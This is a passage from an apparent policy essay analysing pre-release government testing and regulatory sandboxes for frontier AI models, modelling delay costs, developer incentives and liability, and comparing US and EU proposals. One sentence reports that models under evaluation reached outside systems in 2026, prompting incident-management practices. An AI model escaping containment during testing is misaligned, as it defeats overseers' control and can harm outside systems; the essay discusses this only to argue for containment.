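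The American routes are shorter, at up to 30 days under the June 2026 order and 30 days, or 60 with an extension, under the proposed American AI Security Act. For simplicity, suppose the developer releases the model directly to the public, without first releasing it to the order's trusted partners.

| Route | Release date | Delay | Delay as a share of 49 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 March | None | 0% |
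| US order, full period | 31 March | 30 days | 61% |
| American AI Security Act, no extension | 31 March | 30 days | 61% |
| American AI Security Act, with extension | 30 April | 60 days | 122% |
| EU sandbox, with the assumptions given | 29 July | 150 days | 306% |

Suppose a competitor releases a better model on 19 April, 49 days after the original date. After a 30-day review, the developer would lead for only 19 days. After a 60-day review, it would launch 11 days behind its competitor and never lead. The EU route would make it more than three months late. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, an earlier draft of the American order provided for 90 days, which is nearly twice as long as a typical lead.

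These figures assume that the competitor does not wait. If both developers had to spend 30 days in review, the competitor's model would arrive on 19 May and the first developer would again lead for 49 days. The public would get both models a month later, but the gap between the two releases would not change. A developer therefore loses much less from the same review when it is compulsory for everyone.

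Starting earlier would also shorten the wait. If the developer applied to the EU sandbox on 1 November, the authority could decide by 1 February and the parties could settle the plan by 1 March. The developer would then lose only the 30 days of testing. But in November it might be too early to know what the model could do, so the plan would need revising once training finished. It would make more sense to admit the developer once, agree on general terms, and add a short test plan for each new model.

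First place on an index is only a rough measure of how much a delay would hurt a developer. Not all customers switch when a slightly better model appears, and the developer may still have a month of its own safety tests to finish. If the government tests the model during that month, the extra delay could be close to zero. But an authority cannot treat a frontier model like an ordinary sandbox project, because a six-month trial would outlast three or four successive leaders. By the end, the authority might be studying a model that the developer was about to replace.

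### When would a developer choose to enter?

Law and economics studies how legal rules change people's incentives. Applied to sandboxes, it starts from the fact that a developer knows more about its product than the regulator or the customers do. A sandbox can reduce this gap by giving the developer a reason to share what it knows. In simplified form, a developer that thinks only of its own profit will enter if

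G + r × p × L > D + C

G is the value of the guidance and reputation the developer gains. L is what the developer would have to pay if its model caused a disaster, *p* is the probability of that disaster, and *r* is the share of the risk that testing would remove. D is the profit the developer loses through delay, and C covers staff time, fees and the disclosure of secrets.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of damage, and testing would remove a fifth of that risk. The expected saving to society is $100 million. But the developer might have to pay only $5 billion, because victims cannot prove what caused their losses or the company runs out of money. Its own expected saving is $10 million. Suppose also that the guidance and reputation it gains from the sandbox are worth $20 million, the delay costs it $100 million, and its other costs are $10 million. Taking part would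 then bring the developer $30 million in benefits and cost it $110 million, so it stays out of the sandbox.

Economists call the other $90 million an externality, a benefit or cost that falls on people outside the decision. Liability can make the developer take it into account. If the developer had to pay for all the damage, its expected saving would rise to $100 million and its total gain to $120 million, so it would enter.

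If the review were compulsory and every competitor also had to wait, the delay might cost the developer $15 million instead of $100 million, because it would receive most of its revenue later rather than lose it. The total cost would then be $25 million, less than the $30 million the developer would gain from the tests even under the weaker liability rule. The developer would have to take part either way, but a developer that gains from the tests is more likely to point testers to the weaknesses it already suspects.

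The same reasoning may explain why developers cooperate with AISI and CAISI now. Their tests usually fit around a launch date the developer has already chosen, so D is close to zero. Cooperation might fall sharply if the testers asked for two more months.

Voluntary entry also gives the public a skewed picture of the industry. Developers that expect to do well have more reason to enter than those that expect to do badly, so the average result will be better than it would be if every developer took part. Customers could in principle draw their own conclusions about companies that stay away, but only if the authority published a list of participants and customers knew whether a company stayed out because of its safety record or to avoid the delay.

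Liability might also lead some developers to avoid looking for dangers, because a test may leave written proof that the developer knew of a danger before launch, which a victim's lawyer could use in court. Protecting participants from all claims would remove this fear, but it would also remove much of the reason to take care. A better rule would treat prompt action on a serious finding as evidence of reasonable care, and an unexplained refusal to undergo testing as evidence of negligence. Victims could still sue, and developers would no longer be legally safer if they avoided testing.

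The FCA's sandbox attracted start-ups partly because they needed a licence and could get a limited one there. A frontier developer would have a similar reason to enter a sandbox if it faced a compulsory review afterwards and could count its sandbox tests towards that review. A voluntary sandbox would therefore work better alongside a compulsory review than as a replacement for one.

### What a workable scheme would need

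A workable scheme would need a law that covered models before release and applied to every developer above a published threshold. The tests could stay secret. Clear criteria would also protect developers from political favouritism. Tom's Hardware reports a warning from Juan Londoño, a policy analyst at the Cato Institute, that the government could use its role in choosing trusted partners under the June order against companies in conflict with the administration.

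The authority would admit each developer once and agree on standing terms for access, secrecy, security and costs. A non-European developer would already need an authorised representative in the EU to join a sandbox there, and the same representative could handle all of its models. For each model, the parties would agree on a short test plan before training ended. The plan should list the findings that would require a delay.

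The review period should start when the testers have working access to the version the developer intends to release, and to a copy without safeguards. If it started with the application, a developer could deliver the model late and leave the testers only a few days. Thirty days seems a reasonable standard period, with an extension if the testers can show early signs of a serious danger. If the model changes substantially, the testers should run new tests, but only of the abilities and safeguards the change could affect, so that a developer could repair a faulty filter without waiting another month.

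The plan would also have to cover containment, because a test can itself do harm. Models under evaluation reached outside systems in 2026. In October, US agencies published voluntary practices for managing such incidents, The Vanguard USA reports.

An authority separate from the testers should decide whether the model may be released. It should give its reasons and be subject to quick review by a court. It should be able to require stronger safeguards, a limited release, or a delay, since a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may still help defenders repair their networks.

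The summary that the testers publish after release should also give the number of attempts and list what they did not test. The developer should not be able to veto the summary.

Few countries have enough experts to run such a scheme alone. In May 2026, only one of the EU's 27 member states had an operational AI sandbox, according to The Regulatory Review. *Unboxing the complexity of the AI regulatory sandboxes' ecosystem* (Longo, Bagni and Seferi, 2025) recommends joint sandboxes, in which several countries pool staff and equipment. It suggests building sandboxes into the EU's AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support for AI developers. Joint sandboxes would also make it harder for companies to choose a lenient authority.

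Longo and colleagues also want sandboxes to combine AI and cybersecurity compliance, so that a company avoids going through two procedures for one product. This would help the authority assess, for example, whether an attacker can corrupt a model's training data, but not whether the model could break into someone else's network. A frontier model would therefore still need separate capability tests.

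The Council's December 2026 recommendation provides part of a model for cooperation. According to The Brussels Times, the Council calls for procedures to suspend or end experiments that could cause harm, and expects cross-border agreements to set out how authorities share responsibilities. For frontier models, such an agreement should also settle which country tests first and how soon the others get access. Otherwise a developer could face several 30-day reviews in a row.

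### The proposals that come nearest

The EU's sandbox rules already provide for a plan, confidentiality and an exit report. The optional Union-level sandbox would make these available to frontier developers, but only for products built on their models. The American proposals have stronger provisions for compulsory testing and power over a release, but none is called a sandbox.

Gottheimer's American AI Security Act comes closest on timing, because it would require a review before release and set a time limit on it. But the NSA would both run the tests and judge the results, and a late review would not delay the launch.

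Anthropic's draft bill separates these roles better, since outside evaluators would test and a federal judge would decide. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result. That condition would prevent only the most obvious conflict of interest. Evaluators would also review developers periodically, which does not guarantee a test before every release.

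Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's proposal "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill introduced in the House in the summer of 2026. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the bill as potentially the first comprehensive framework for federal oversight of frontier AI.

A bill under negotiation in the Senate would create a legal duty and a power to stop a release, neither of which a contract can supply. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the talks between Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the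 developer could challenge the decision in federal court.

The duty of care would address the incentive problem if courts or regulators enforced it, by making it harder for a developer to ignore harm to outsiders. The power to block would make stopping conditions effective. But the negotiators had published no text by mid-September and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

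They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement must require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models. If Congress left the tests entirely to developers, the government would have to rely on a developer's own evidence when deciding whether to block its model.
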